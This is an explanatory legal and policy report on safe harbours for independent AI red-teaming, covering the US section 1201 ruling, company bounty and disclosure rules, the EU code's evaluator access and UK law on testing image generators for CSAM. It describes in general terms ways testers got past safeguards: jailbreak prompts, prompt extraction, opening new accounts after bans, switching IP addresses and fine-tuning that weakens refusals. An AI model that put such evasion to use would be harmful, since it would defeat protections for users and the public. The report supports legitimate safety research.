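The request began with one person, Jonathan Weiss, who petitioned for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". The Register's recommendation, published as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), notes that Weiss proposed no legal wording and took no part in the hearings. HackerOne, the technology policy company OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for security research, wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" in general, including discrimination, fake sexual imagery and copyright infringement as well as bias. They were supported by a group of academics, some of whom had co-written the 2024 safe harbour proposal by Longpre and colleagues. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department each wrote to stress the value of such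 research.

The supporters said that researchers faced three kinds of barrier: accounts that providers could close, limits on how many prompts a user could send, and the models' safeguards. They feared losing their accounts, and said that possible liability under section 1201 made matters worse. Their best-documented case came from *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts. The study included only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspension.

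The Register's list of opponents names no AI developer. The objections came from ACT, a trade association for app makers; two bodies concerned with copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of entertainment trade associations. The copy-protection bodies pointed out that manufacturers were starting to put AI into players and televisions. An exemption for any device "on which an AI system operates" might therefore let people bypass the copy protection on films.

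The opponents' more important argument was that the supporters had not identified a digital lock they needed to break. The providers' terms of service stopped them, and the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. ACT added that legislators were still working on AI and should settle such questions.

### Why the Register refused

The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. This resolved the concern about disc players. It also fit the evidence, since nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on models that people can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama 2. The supporters' draft required the operator's permission for research on other people's computers. The Register dropped this condition because the supporters' complaint was about operators that refused permission.

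She then considered whether the research would infringe copyright, and largely accepted the supporters' case. Copyright probably protects some programs in an AI system, but it is unsettled whether it protects the models, and a chatbot's users may never gain access to the model itself. Even if a tester's conduct looked like infringement, all four factors that American courts weigh would favour treating it as fair use, which is lawful.

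The petition failed on causation. Its supporters had to show that, without section 1201, they could lawfully get the access they needed. But even with an exemption, a provider could close their accounts, refuse to sell them more usage, change a model mid-study or conceal which model was running. The Register cited Longpre and colleagues, who supported the exemption but had written in their safe harbour paper that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions.

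She also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. A login system is a typical access control, and hacking one could violate section 1201, but the researchers had described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission does not circumvent a login system.

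Rate limits on prompts were an easier case because they require users to hold back, whereas a lock requires them to supply something. A program that waits longer after each error message is meant to comply with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write one. Switching between internet addresses did not appear to get past an effective control either, though it looks more evasive and the finding rested on what the Register called a thin record.

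The Register distinguished between safeguards that filter prompts and answers, hidden instructions that the developer adds to each prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. None of these requires the user to enter anything like a key, and an almost endless variety of prompts will get past them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other. The technique most like traditional circumvention was adding the kind of meaningless string that Kilovaty treats as a sign of intent. But the Register thought that such strings might impair a model's training no more than clever wording does, or even than a harmless prompt that produces a forbidden answer by accident.

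She was similarly doubtful about fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but a study the academics had cited found that this also happens when users don't intend it, so the refusals are unlikely to count as an effective lock.

Finally, she found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. *Masterkey* described tests of chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and nothing suggested that the company had threatened a claim under section 1201. The supporters had described a general "chilling effect" but named no study that anyone had dropped because of the statute. Such examples are hard to collect, but if university lawyers were often stopping projects over section 1201, the supporters should have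 been able to find one affected researcher.

NTIA disagreed with the Register on two points. It gave more weight to academics' stated fear of liability. It also argued that a prompt designed to extract a system's hidden instructions could be circumvention, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. The Librarian nevertheless adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

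### How much the researchers won

The Hacking Policy Council could reasonably call the refusal a partial win, because it had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that common testing techniques were lawful under section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing for the Council's side, says researchers threatened under section 1201 may now have grounds to call the threat bogus, an argument Hanna could show her university's lawyers.

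In some ways the Register's reasoning is better for testers than an exemption. It doesn't expire after three years, as an exemption would, and it applies to people whose testing would not meet a definition of good-faith research, such as curious customers. The Register also worried that an exemption would imply that everyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

Some supporters have overstated the decision. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that it "clearly states" that many common methods do not violate section 1201. But the Register wrote only that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply to the research, and she repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her. Her view does not bind a court, and NTIA's disagreement shows that informed readers can differ. Both HackerOne and the Council also list "prompt injection" among the cleared techniques, but her analysis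 discusses only jailbreak prompts. Prompt injection can include extracting hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence accused Doximity of doing and NTIA thought might be circumvention.

Other techniques are clearly still risky, such as hacking a login system or breaking encryption for a purpose other than security. Suppose Hanna wants to know whether a face-recognition model on her own phone works worst on dark-skinned women, and the manufacturer has encrypted the model. To test it thoroughly, she may have to decrypt it. Because she owns the phone, the security exemption would probably cover a search for vulnerabilities, but a study of bias might fall outside it, and section 1201 could then prohibit the decryption. The supporters gave no examples of research on such devices, so the Register never decided the question. Even with an exemption, Hanna could face a claim if she shared her decryption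 tool with other researchers.

The refusal also does not protect researchers from claims for breach of contract or under the CFAA. A judge in a CFAA case might adopt the Register's point that a jailbreak prompt is processed like any other, but would be applying a differently worded statute.

An exemption would probably have required testers to act in good faith and avoid harm. If section 1201 does not apply, it imposes no such conditions, and a fraudster's jailbreak prompt has the same status under it as Hanna's. How testers handle harmful output then depends on their own restraint, backed by the provider's power to close accounts and the opinion of their peers. The U.S. Copyright Office found that the researchers behind the cited studies took precautions, such as adding warnings, redacting harmful passages and publishing only a few examples. The precautions varied, however, and one paper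 included four complete outputs in an appendix. Researchers were less willing to respect a provider's decision to exclude them, as the artist's extra accounts show. The Register added that finding new accounts to be outside section 1201 did not mean she endorsed the practice.

Another exemption in the same proceeding shows how the rules can pressure researchers to be careful. Academics may break the locks on e-books and films to build collections for computer analysis, provided that their institutions keep the copies secure. The Association of American Publishers complained that none of the ten institutions it had written to had confirmed their safeguards. The researchers' side replied that trade associations had sent their letters to the wrong people and set very short deadlines. The Register kept the exemption but gave trade associations, as well as copyright owners, the right to make reasonable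 requests for information about security. Under section 1201, AI testers have no comparable duty to explain how they store dangerous output.

### The proceeding that opened in 2026

The Copyright Office began its next review on 9 June 2026, with petitions due by 24 August. On 28 October it published a notice of proposed rulemaking listing the requests that will go forward. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which now needs a full review.

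The exemption for security research is therefore likely to continue. The computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin were among those who asked for its renewal, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. But the simplified renewal process cannot change an exemption's wording, so it cannot extend this one to tests for bias or toxic language. In 2024 NTIA suggested reading "security" broadly enough to include some of those tests. The Register declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand the security exemption. Anyone who wanted the broader reading this time had to file a separate petition.

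It is not clear whether anyone petitioned for an exemption for AI research in the round that Gayed (2026) covers in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*. Gayed reports that the Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and grouped the matters for full review into ten classes. Gayed describes six of these classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six is for AI research, although one of the other four could be.

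Gayed quotes the Office's statement in the notice that the exemption for computer analysis permits breaking locks to compile training data for AI models. An academic at a non-profit university may therefore break the lock on an e-book to train a model, within that exemption's limits, but has no clear permission to break the lock on a model to test it for bias.

Supporters of the ten classes must file their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. If one of the classes covers AI research, its supporters will need to identify a real lock, such as encryption on a phone, and a study that section 1201 prevented, both of which were missing in 2024. The new exemptions will not take effect until October 2027.

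## What AI companies promise to outside testers

Current hacking and copyright law probably allow most of Hanna's testing, but the chatbot's developer wrote the terms she agreed to and controls her account. In July 2023 the leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, judged that few of the companies had kept this commitment. Researchers, a bug bounty company and the European Union have since drafted more specific promises for companies to make.

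### The 2024 proposal

The paper by Longpre and colleagues had 23 authors, who between them had tested AI models and studied the law on testing them. One was Reid Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending. Midjourney gave no refunds, so repeated suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney also warned people who knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

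Much of the harm to research happened without any company taking action. Many researchers waited until someone else had tested a model in a certain way, then kept to the same limits as that study. Most of the work focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers could download Llama 2 and attack it on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. ChatGPT had a huge number of users, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

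Some companies ran programmes that gave chosen researchers access, but applicants without contacts might never hear back. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. The existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous.

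They drafted model wording for both of their proposed safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company promises not to threaten or bring legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. It also agrees to treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

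Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts and does not limit research because the results might hurt its interests. It also offers independent review of research proposals, hears appeals against suspensions, and restores accounts it should not have closed.

In return, researchers practise coordinated disclosure, test only the systems the company has listed and leave other people's data alone. But they may investigate any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids, which would include a chatbot's answers about nerve agents.

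The most important condition, according to Longpre and colleagues, was that companies should not judge good faith at their "sole discretion", as Meta and Anthropic then did. If Hanna embarrasses a company that has this power, it can decide that she acted in bad faith and that its promise never applied to her. The promise would still have some value, because breaking it would make the company look bad, but it would not do much to reassure her university's lawyers.

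Because a company can waive only its own claims, the authors recommended that governments provide separate protection for testing that may produce illegal content.

An open letter by the same researchers asked companies for basic protections and fairer access. More than 350 people signed it, and its supporters included the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA). In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

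In 2025, several of the same researchers addressed flaw reporting in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, the paper proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected. Ellis draws on software security to make a similar case in *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*, on the blog of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd.

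### HackerOne's safe harbour, clause by clause

In January 2026, HackerOne launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a short standard text that companies can attach to their programmes for receiving reports. It resembles the 2024 draft of the legal safe harbour. A company that adopts the statement declares that good-faith AI research is authorised activity and makes three commitments.

It exempts the researcher, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or acceptable use policies that would interfere with the research. Hanna could therefore jailbreak the chatbot without breaking her contract. The exemption presumably covers only the research, so it would not excuse her if she also used the account to send spam.

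The company also agrees not to sue the researcher or report her, even for bypassing technological measures that protect the system. The promise about reporting was not in the 2024 draft, and it is useful because a prosecutor who never hears from the company is less likely to open a case. But HackerOne's text omits the draft's promise not to *threaten* legal action. Threats alone have often stopped security research, and a company could send Hanna an alarming letter without breaching the terms.

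If someone other than the company takes legal action against a tester, the company will take steps to make it known that she conducted good-faith research. She has to ask for this help, and the company has to give it only to the extent that it has the information. The company does not commit to paying for her lawyer or any damages.

The definition of good-faith AI research closely follows the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, with some changes. It covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which should be broad enough to include studies of bias and dangerous advice. It also drops the requirement that testing be the researcher's sole purpose. The researcher must still design the work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.

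Hanna must also use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users. She is mostly worried about people who don't use the chatbot but could be harmed by someone who does. A sensible reader would probably accept that a chatbot is safer if it doesn't explain nerve agents, but the clause could easily have included the public.

HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor. None of these examples helps Hanna decide how many chemistry answers to collect or how long to keep them. The statement tells researchers to ask the company before doing anything doubtful, though some will worry that the company will refuse.

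The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a pharmacy chain adopts the statement for a chatbot that runs on another developer's model, it can let Hanna test the chatbot, but it cannot make the promise on the developer's behalf, and the developer could still object to her jailbreak. The promise also applies only to research "reported to us while this program is active". This seems to require a report even from a researcher who found nothing wrong, so Hanna would be unwise to publish a reassuring result without reporting it to the company.

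The statement omits two of the demands from 2024. HackerOne's guidance tells companies not to decide on their own whether a tester acted in good faith, but the statement doesn't include this rule. The exemption from the terms of service removes the usual ground for suspending Hanna, but the company doesn't promise to keep her account open or to hear an appeal if an automated filter closes it.

HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour. Those that do get a badge on their programme page. Once a company has opted in, only HackerOne's staff can switch the AI safe harbour off, which prevents the company from dropping it on impulse.

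It is unclear whether any large AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, although it listed Anthropic among its customers. The May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty programme shows no AI safe harbour, and neither does the record of its separate disclosure programme, although the disclosure programme did have the older protection. OpenAI runs its main bounty programme through Bugcrowd, so it would have to adopt the wording in some other way. Johnson asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the framework in January 2026, but neither had commented by the time the article appeared.

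### What the companies' own rules allow

Without a common standard, a tester has to read each company's rules, which are spread over several documents. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. It starts with Anthropic's, the most detailed, and looks for matching clauses in the others. OpenAI's were the next most extensive. Google's were hard to find because they are split between a general policy on generative AI, separate terms for programmers who use its Gemini models, and broader terms for its programming interfaces.

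All five companies prohibit what Davidson and colleagues call platform abuse, a category that often includes breaching a model's guardrails. They conclude that the policies would prohibit independent research on breaching guardrails, whether or not the researcher calls it red teaming. They took their headings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, so a gap under another company's name may only mean that the company uses broader language. A shorter policy may be no more permissive, because it often leaves the company more freedom to decide what counts as abuse.

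Some clauses restrict research unrelated to jailbreaks. OpenAI requires its approval for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic prohibits most systems for inferring people's emotions, and several companies forbid passing off a chatbot as a human, which a psychology experiment might naturally involve. The researchers propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under suitable ethical oversight, modelled on the licences that give academics access to commercial software and data. Hanna, who has a university ethics board, could meet that condition more easily than a hobbyist.

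OpenAI comes closest to protecting her, although it would take her some time to discover this. Its consumer terms, which ConductAtlas dates to 1 January 2026, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its education terms contain the same ban, so a university account would not help her. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) also forbid using its services for weapons development, although users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

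The protection is in the rules of the bug bounty programme. In the version available in November 2025, OpenAI tells readers in capital letters to stop and read a passage that puts jailbreaks out of scope, such as "getting the model to tell you how to do bad things". OpenAI reasonably explains that these problems are not separate bugs that an engineer can simply repair, and that researchers should report them through a different form. But in the same passage it promises safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". The policy also takes precedence over other agreements that conflict with it, so Hanna could argue that this promise overrides the ban in the consumer terms.

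She would have to keep her findings confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, which it aims to do within 90 days but does not commit to. The rules also limit testing to in-scope systems, which is confusing for someone studying an out-of-scope problem. She might lose her account despite the promise, since OpenAI warns elsewhere that users who circumvent its safeguards can lose access. OpenAI (2026) again excluded jailbreaks from the public bounty for safety problems that it launched in March, though it runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

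Anthropic asks researchers to report jailbreaks but does not clearly protect the people who look for them. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" but asks researchers to email the company about any jailbreaks they encounter. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 makes a similar request. Its safe harbour applies to people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to find and disclose vulnerabilities under the policy. Longpre and colleagues had already criticised the "sole determination" clause in 2024.

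Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow a list of guidelines. One is to exploit a flaw no further than "minimally required" to prove that it exists. Hanna's study fits this guideline less clearly the more thorough it is. Researchers must also keep a flaw confidential until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. They can still report similar flaws to other companies. If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version still applies to flaws they have already disclosed.

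Anthropic has allowed some jailbreak research through separate programmes. In 2026 it invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model that unlock help with hacking. That programme would not cover a chemist with a general interest in the model's safety.

The evidence on the remaining companies is older or more limited. *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), part of a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, states that Google accepted reports of certain attacks on its models, such as extracting training data, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta appears to have limited its bounties to privacy and security problems. The table gives each company's latest position for which there is good evidence, so the dates differ.

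| Company | Forbids | Permits or promises | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bypassing safety mitigations (January 2026) | Safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows its bounty rules (November 2025) | When researchers may publish; whether to close accounts |
| Anthropic | Platform abuse (November 2025) | Safe harbour for security flaws, excluding jailbreaks; welcomes jailbreak reports by email (May 2026) | The final decision on good faith; when researchers may publish |
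| Google | Platform abuse (November 2025) | Bounties for some attacks on models, excluding jailbreaks (July 2025) | Account closures, with no appeals process that Longpre and colleagues could find (March 2024) |
| Meta | Jailbreaks and bypassing guardrails (March 2024) | Bounties for privacy and security problems (July 2025) | The final decision on good faith; access even to the downloadable Llama 2 (March 2024) |
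| xAI | Platform abuse (November 2025) | Access for evaluators under the EU code, whose safety chapter it signed | Suspension of users who misuse its Grok chatbot (January 2026) |

These rules can change during a study. Davidson and colleagues note that companies revise their terms at irregular intervals, usually making them stricter. A researcher with a three-year grant may have promised her funder results that the terms no longer let her obtain. If she compares five companies' models, she has to keep track of five sets of rules.

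### The EU code's promise to evaluators

The European Union has produced the most detailed promise so far. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from those capabilities. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that describes how developers can comply. The code's safety chapter covers loss of human control, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the category that includes Hanna's question about nerve agents.

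The main provision for outside testers is Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to their most capable released version of the model for the risk in question. Evaluators also get the model's chains of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, where these are available, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This last item could save Hanna a great deal of work, because she could ask the model what it knows about chemistry without jailbreaking it first.

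Companies need not provide this access if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. They publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and may use stricter ones for the version with fewer safeguards. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

Signatories also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' testing or publications. This combines the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for. It depends on five conditions:

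- The evaluators do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data anyway, they collect only what they need, do not spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that would seriously endanger the public.
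- They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosing a flaw on an agreed timetable does not count as a threat.
- They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under the code, that procedure cannot let a company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". This limit is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90 days in computer security, and is much firmer than OpenAI's aim or Anthropic's open-ended wait.

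The exception may matter most for the findings that are hardest to publish. The code's example of a good reason for a longer delay is a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk. If Hanna found a reliable way to get nerve agent instructions from a model, the company could reasonably ask her to wait longer, and the code doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement about how long. The public safety condition is also vague about her work. She would presumably meet it by testing for dangerous answers and storing them securely, and break it by trying the instructions in a laboratory, but many cases fall between these two.

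The larger limitation is that the promise covers only evaluators a company has accepted. Hanna could apply, but the code would not protect her if she simply bought a subscription and started questioning the model. The word "adequate" also leaves room for interpretation about how many evaluators a company accepts and how much access they get. A second provision, Appendix 3.5, requires independent evaluations as part of the full risk assessment, which companies carry out before release and at other times. Evaluators must have expertise in the relevant risk, handle information securely, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The appendix does not repeat the promise against retaliation, and a company may go without outside evaluators if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

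Regulators can enforce all this only indirectly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Google and OpenAI are among the signatories on the Commission's list, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, and xAI signed up to the safety chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The experts who led the safety chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

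According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to breaches of the Act, which requires adversarial testing but does not ban retaliation against outside testers. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account in retaliation, the Commission could treat this as evidence that the company was not managing its risks as it had said, but it probably could not fine the company for the closure alone.

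The evaluator has even less power. She could write to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, but the code gives her no right to compensation or to the return of her account. An uncooperative company could also choose more accommodating evaluators next time, and its published selection criteria might make this hard to prove.

### Whether misusers could pose as researchers

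The companies' main objection to broader promises is that they cannot tell researchers from people who want harmful answers. If a company announces that researchers may jailbreak its chatbot, anyone it catches doing so can claim to be a researcher. When OpenAI launched a scheme that gives trusted cybersecurity defenders access to its most capable models, it said that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer who intends to fix them or from someone planning an attack.

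Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should protect certain conduct, whoever the person is, an idea they take from an earlier proposal for social media research. Nobody then has to decide in advance whether Hanna is honest. If the company later accuses her of misuse, she has to show that she followed the rules, for example by reporting promptly and keeping dangerous details confidential. An impostor who wanted the chemistry for himself would normally have no report to point to. He could write one after the company caught him, but the dates would look suspicious. An impostor who reported a minor flaw and kept a serious one secret would be harder to detect.

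A company's promise not to sue honest researchers is of little use to someone who poses as one while planning to poison people. The prospect of a claim for breach of contract is unlikely to deter him anyway. The promise does not require the company to weaken the chatbot's refusals, so he would get only the answers he could have got without it, and the criminal law would still apply to him.

The answer is weaker when the company promises to keep accounts open. A jailbreak may take hundreds of attempts, and closing the account is one of the few ways to interrupt them. If the company judges the user's conduct only after the attempts have finished, he may already have the instructions he wanted. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from malicious users is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour, and they suggest two ways to handle it.

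One proposal is for trusted organisations to approve researchers in advance. A university could receive its own keys to a company's models, pass them to its staff and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has similarly helped give researchers access to Meta's social media data. This would make it harder to pose as a researcher, since an impostor would first have to fool an institution that is responsible for misuse. But it would exclude many hobbyists, and companies might choose only a few partners and leave out the more critical ones.

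The other option is to let companies suspend accounts first and review the cases afterwards, preferably with independent reviewers. Hanna might lose a week's work before she got her account back. The impostor would have to identify himself and explain his chemistry questions to a reviewer, which he would probably want to avoid. For the most dangerous subjects, this seems better than immunity from suspension, provided that someone reads the appeals. In 2024 some companies already had more applications for research access than their staff could handle.

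The problem is more serious under the EU code because it includes access to models with few safeguards. An impostor with this access could use models that ordinary customers can't buy, and judging his conduct afterwards couldn't undo what he had learned. In this case companies are right to insist on checking people first, and the code lets them.

The case for keeping the current bans also depends on how well they prevent misuse. Davidson and colleagues describe how Grok users produced at least 20,000 sexualised images, some of children, in the weeks after 25 December 2025, although xAI had said it would suspend people for this. Bans do give companies a clear reason to close accounts. But the people most likely to read and obey the terms are researchers with jobs and reputations to protect, and Longpre and colleagues fear that this leaves malicious users exploring flaws that nobody else has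 dared to study.

At most, the objection shows that companies sometimes need to act before they know who they are dealing with. It doesn't justify letting them make the final decision on whether a tester acted in good faith, because an independent reviewer could examine the same logs after the company had closed the account.

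## Testing image models for child abuse imagery: Britain and the United States

The EU code lets a company give chosen evaluators a model with few safeguards, but it cannot make everything they do with that model lawful. Suppose Fernhill, a small child protection charity in Leeds, wants to know whether a popular image generator will produce CSAM. Its staff would type in requests like those an abuser might make. If the safeguards failed, Fernhill would have CSAM on its computers, and whoever typed the request would probably have committed a serious crime by making it. Britain has passed a law that could let approved bodies run this test, though nobody seems able to use it yet. The United States has no equivalent law.

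### Why permission and good intentions do not help

A developer can authorise Hanna's jailbreaks, but its consent does not protect Fernhill, because making CSAM is an offence whether or not anyone agrees to it. Fernhill's motive doesn't help much either, since someone who requests an illegal image to test whether a model will produce it can hardly claim to have made it by accident.

The habits that normally show a researcher's good faith increase the legal risk here. Hanna keeps her transcripts, asks a colleague to reproduce her results and sends the details to the company. But Fernhill would possess CSAM if it kept its images, and would distribute CSAM if it emailed them to the developer. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords that developers and public safety organisations both faced "significant legal jeopardy" from such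 tests.

Even with legal protection, testers would still have reason to be cautious. Someone may have to look at the results, and studies of content moderators and police officers have documented the emotional toll of seeing such material. A careful charity would want to limit how many images it made and how many of its staff saw them.

### Testing for the ingredients

Testers without legal protection check separately whether a model can produce sexual images of adults and whether it can produce ordinary images of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them into an illegal image.

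This method works best when an ingredient is missing. If the developer removed all sexual images from the training data and the model cannot draw nudity, it probably cannot produce CSAM unless somebody trains it further. But a generator that offers adult content and also draws children will fail the ingredient test every time, however well its developer's filter stops it from combining the two. Fernhill wants to know whether the filter works, and it can't find that out from the ingredient test.

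The method also leaves out most of the work of elicitation, so it does not show whether persistence or unusual wording defeats the filter, or whether the generator treats an uploaded photograph differently from a written description. A company could run suspicious requests through its filter with the image generator switched off and count how many got through. Fernhill cannot do that from outside the company, and the count would not show what the model would have produced.

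Downloadable models pose a further problem because users can add components or train them on new pictures. Testing the original version gives little indication of how easily someone could alter it. Researchers are trying to design models that resist such changes, but many of their methods require training on what the model must not learn, and in this case they generally cannot lawfully hold that material.

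### What British law forbids

British law covered photorealistic images of child abuse long before AI models could generate them. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that in 1994 Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs, however they were made. A 1988 Act covers possession, and a 2009 Act covers certain non-photographic images, such as cartoons. The criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson points out that it can be unclear which offence applies to a very realistic image that still looks artificial. This uncertainty is mainly a problem for prosecutors, because a tester could be guilty either way.

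The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April. Under section 72, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA (child sexual abuse) image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Under the text published by the UK government, a generator can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence could cover a downloaded model file or a website.

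The new offence covers only generators "made or adapted for use" in creating such images. A general-purpose model with weak safeguards probably does not meet that description, because its developer made it for other things, but a copy trained on abuse images does. If Fernhill only types requests into a popular service, it mainly has to worry about the older offences. The new one matters if it wants to examine the specialised tools that abusers exchange, and even more if it wants to measure how little extra training an ordinary model needs to produce such images, because that experiment would mean making an illegal generator.

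Some of the defences would not help a deliberate tester. One protects people who received a generator unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and another protects those who had no reason to suspect what it was. A third covers the intelligence agencies, and a fourth covers the communications regulator Ofcom and anyone who assists it with its online safety work. Fernhill might be protected if Ofcom asked for its help. Otherwise it would have to prove in court that its test qualified for the defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime.

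If an organisation commits the offence with the consent of a manager or director, that person is guilty too, so Fernhill's chief executive could face prosecution for approving the project. The offence also applies to British nationals and organisations acting abroad, so moving the work to an overseas office would not help.

### The technology testing defence

Section 111 of the Act, headed "technology testing defence", allows the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to make regulations giving defences to people the minister has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". The section protects no one by itself, so Fernhill would need both the regulations and its own authorisation before it could begin testing.

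The Act defines testing by its purpose. An authorised tester may investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, which would cover a specialised tool found on an abusers' forum. A tester may also investigate whether a technology "may be used" to create such material, and this would apply to a popular image generator. The definition does not exclude models already on sale, although the BBC described the plan as a way to assess models before their release.

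The definition also covers activities "in connection with" a test. That presumably includes storing the images securely and showing them to a colleague who needs to check them. It is less clear whether a developer could use the images afterwards to train a better filter, since that might not count as testing.

Section 112 lists the offences that the regulations can cover, with a dozen provisions for England and Wales and similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offences include making and possessing child abuse images, possessing a generator of such images, and several offences unrelated to children. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) introduced the plan as one for testing AI models for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM. The minister can change the list by regulations, but for now it covers only sexual, obscene and similarly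 offensive material, so it would not cover Hanna's chemistry questions.

The list also includes possession of a "paedophile manual". Section 75 of the Act, which was not yet in force in August 2026, widens that offence to include guidance on creating child abuse images. A test report that listed the requests that got past a filter might count as such guidance, so Fernhill could need the defence for its written findings even after it had deleted every image.

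The regulations can only provide defences to crimes. They would not require the developer to give Fernhill access, and the developer could still close Fernhill's account for breaking the terms of service. As well as the minister's permission, Fernhill would need something like the technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

Most of the practical rules are still to come. The Act says that the regulations may:

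- attach conditions to an authorisation, or let the minister set them case by case
- provide for the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation
- charge testers fees to recover the government's costs
- create new offences, punishable by a fine, for breaking the conditions

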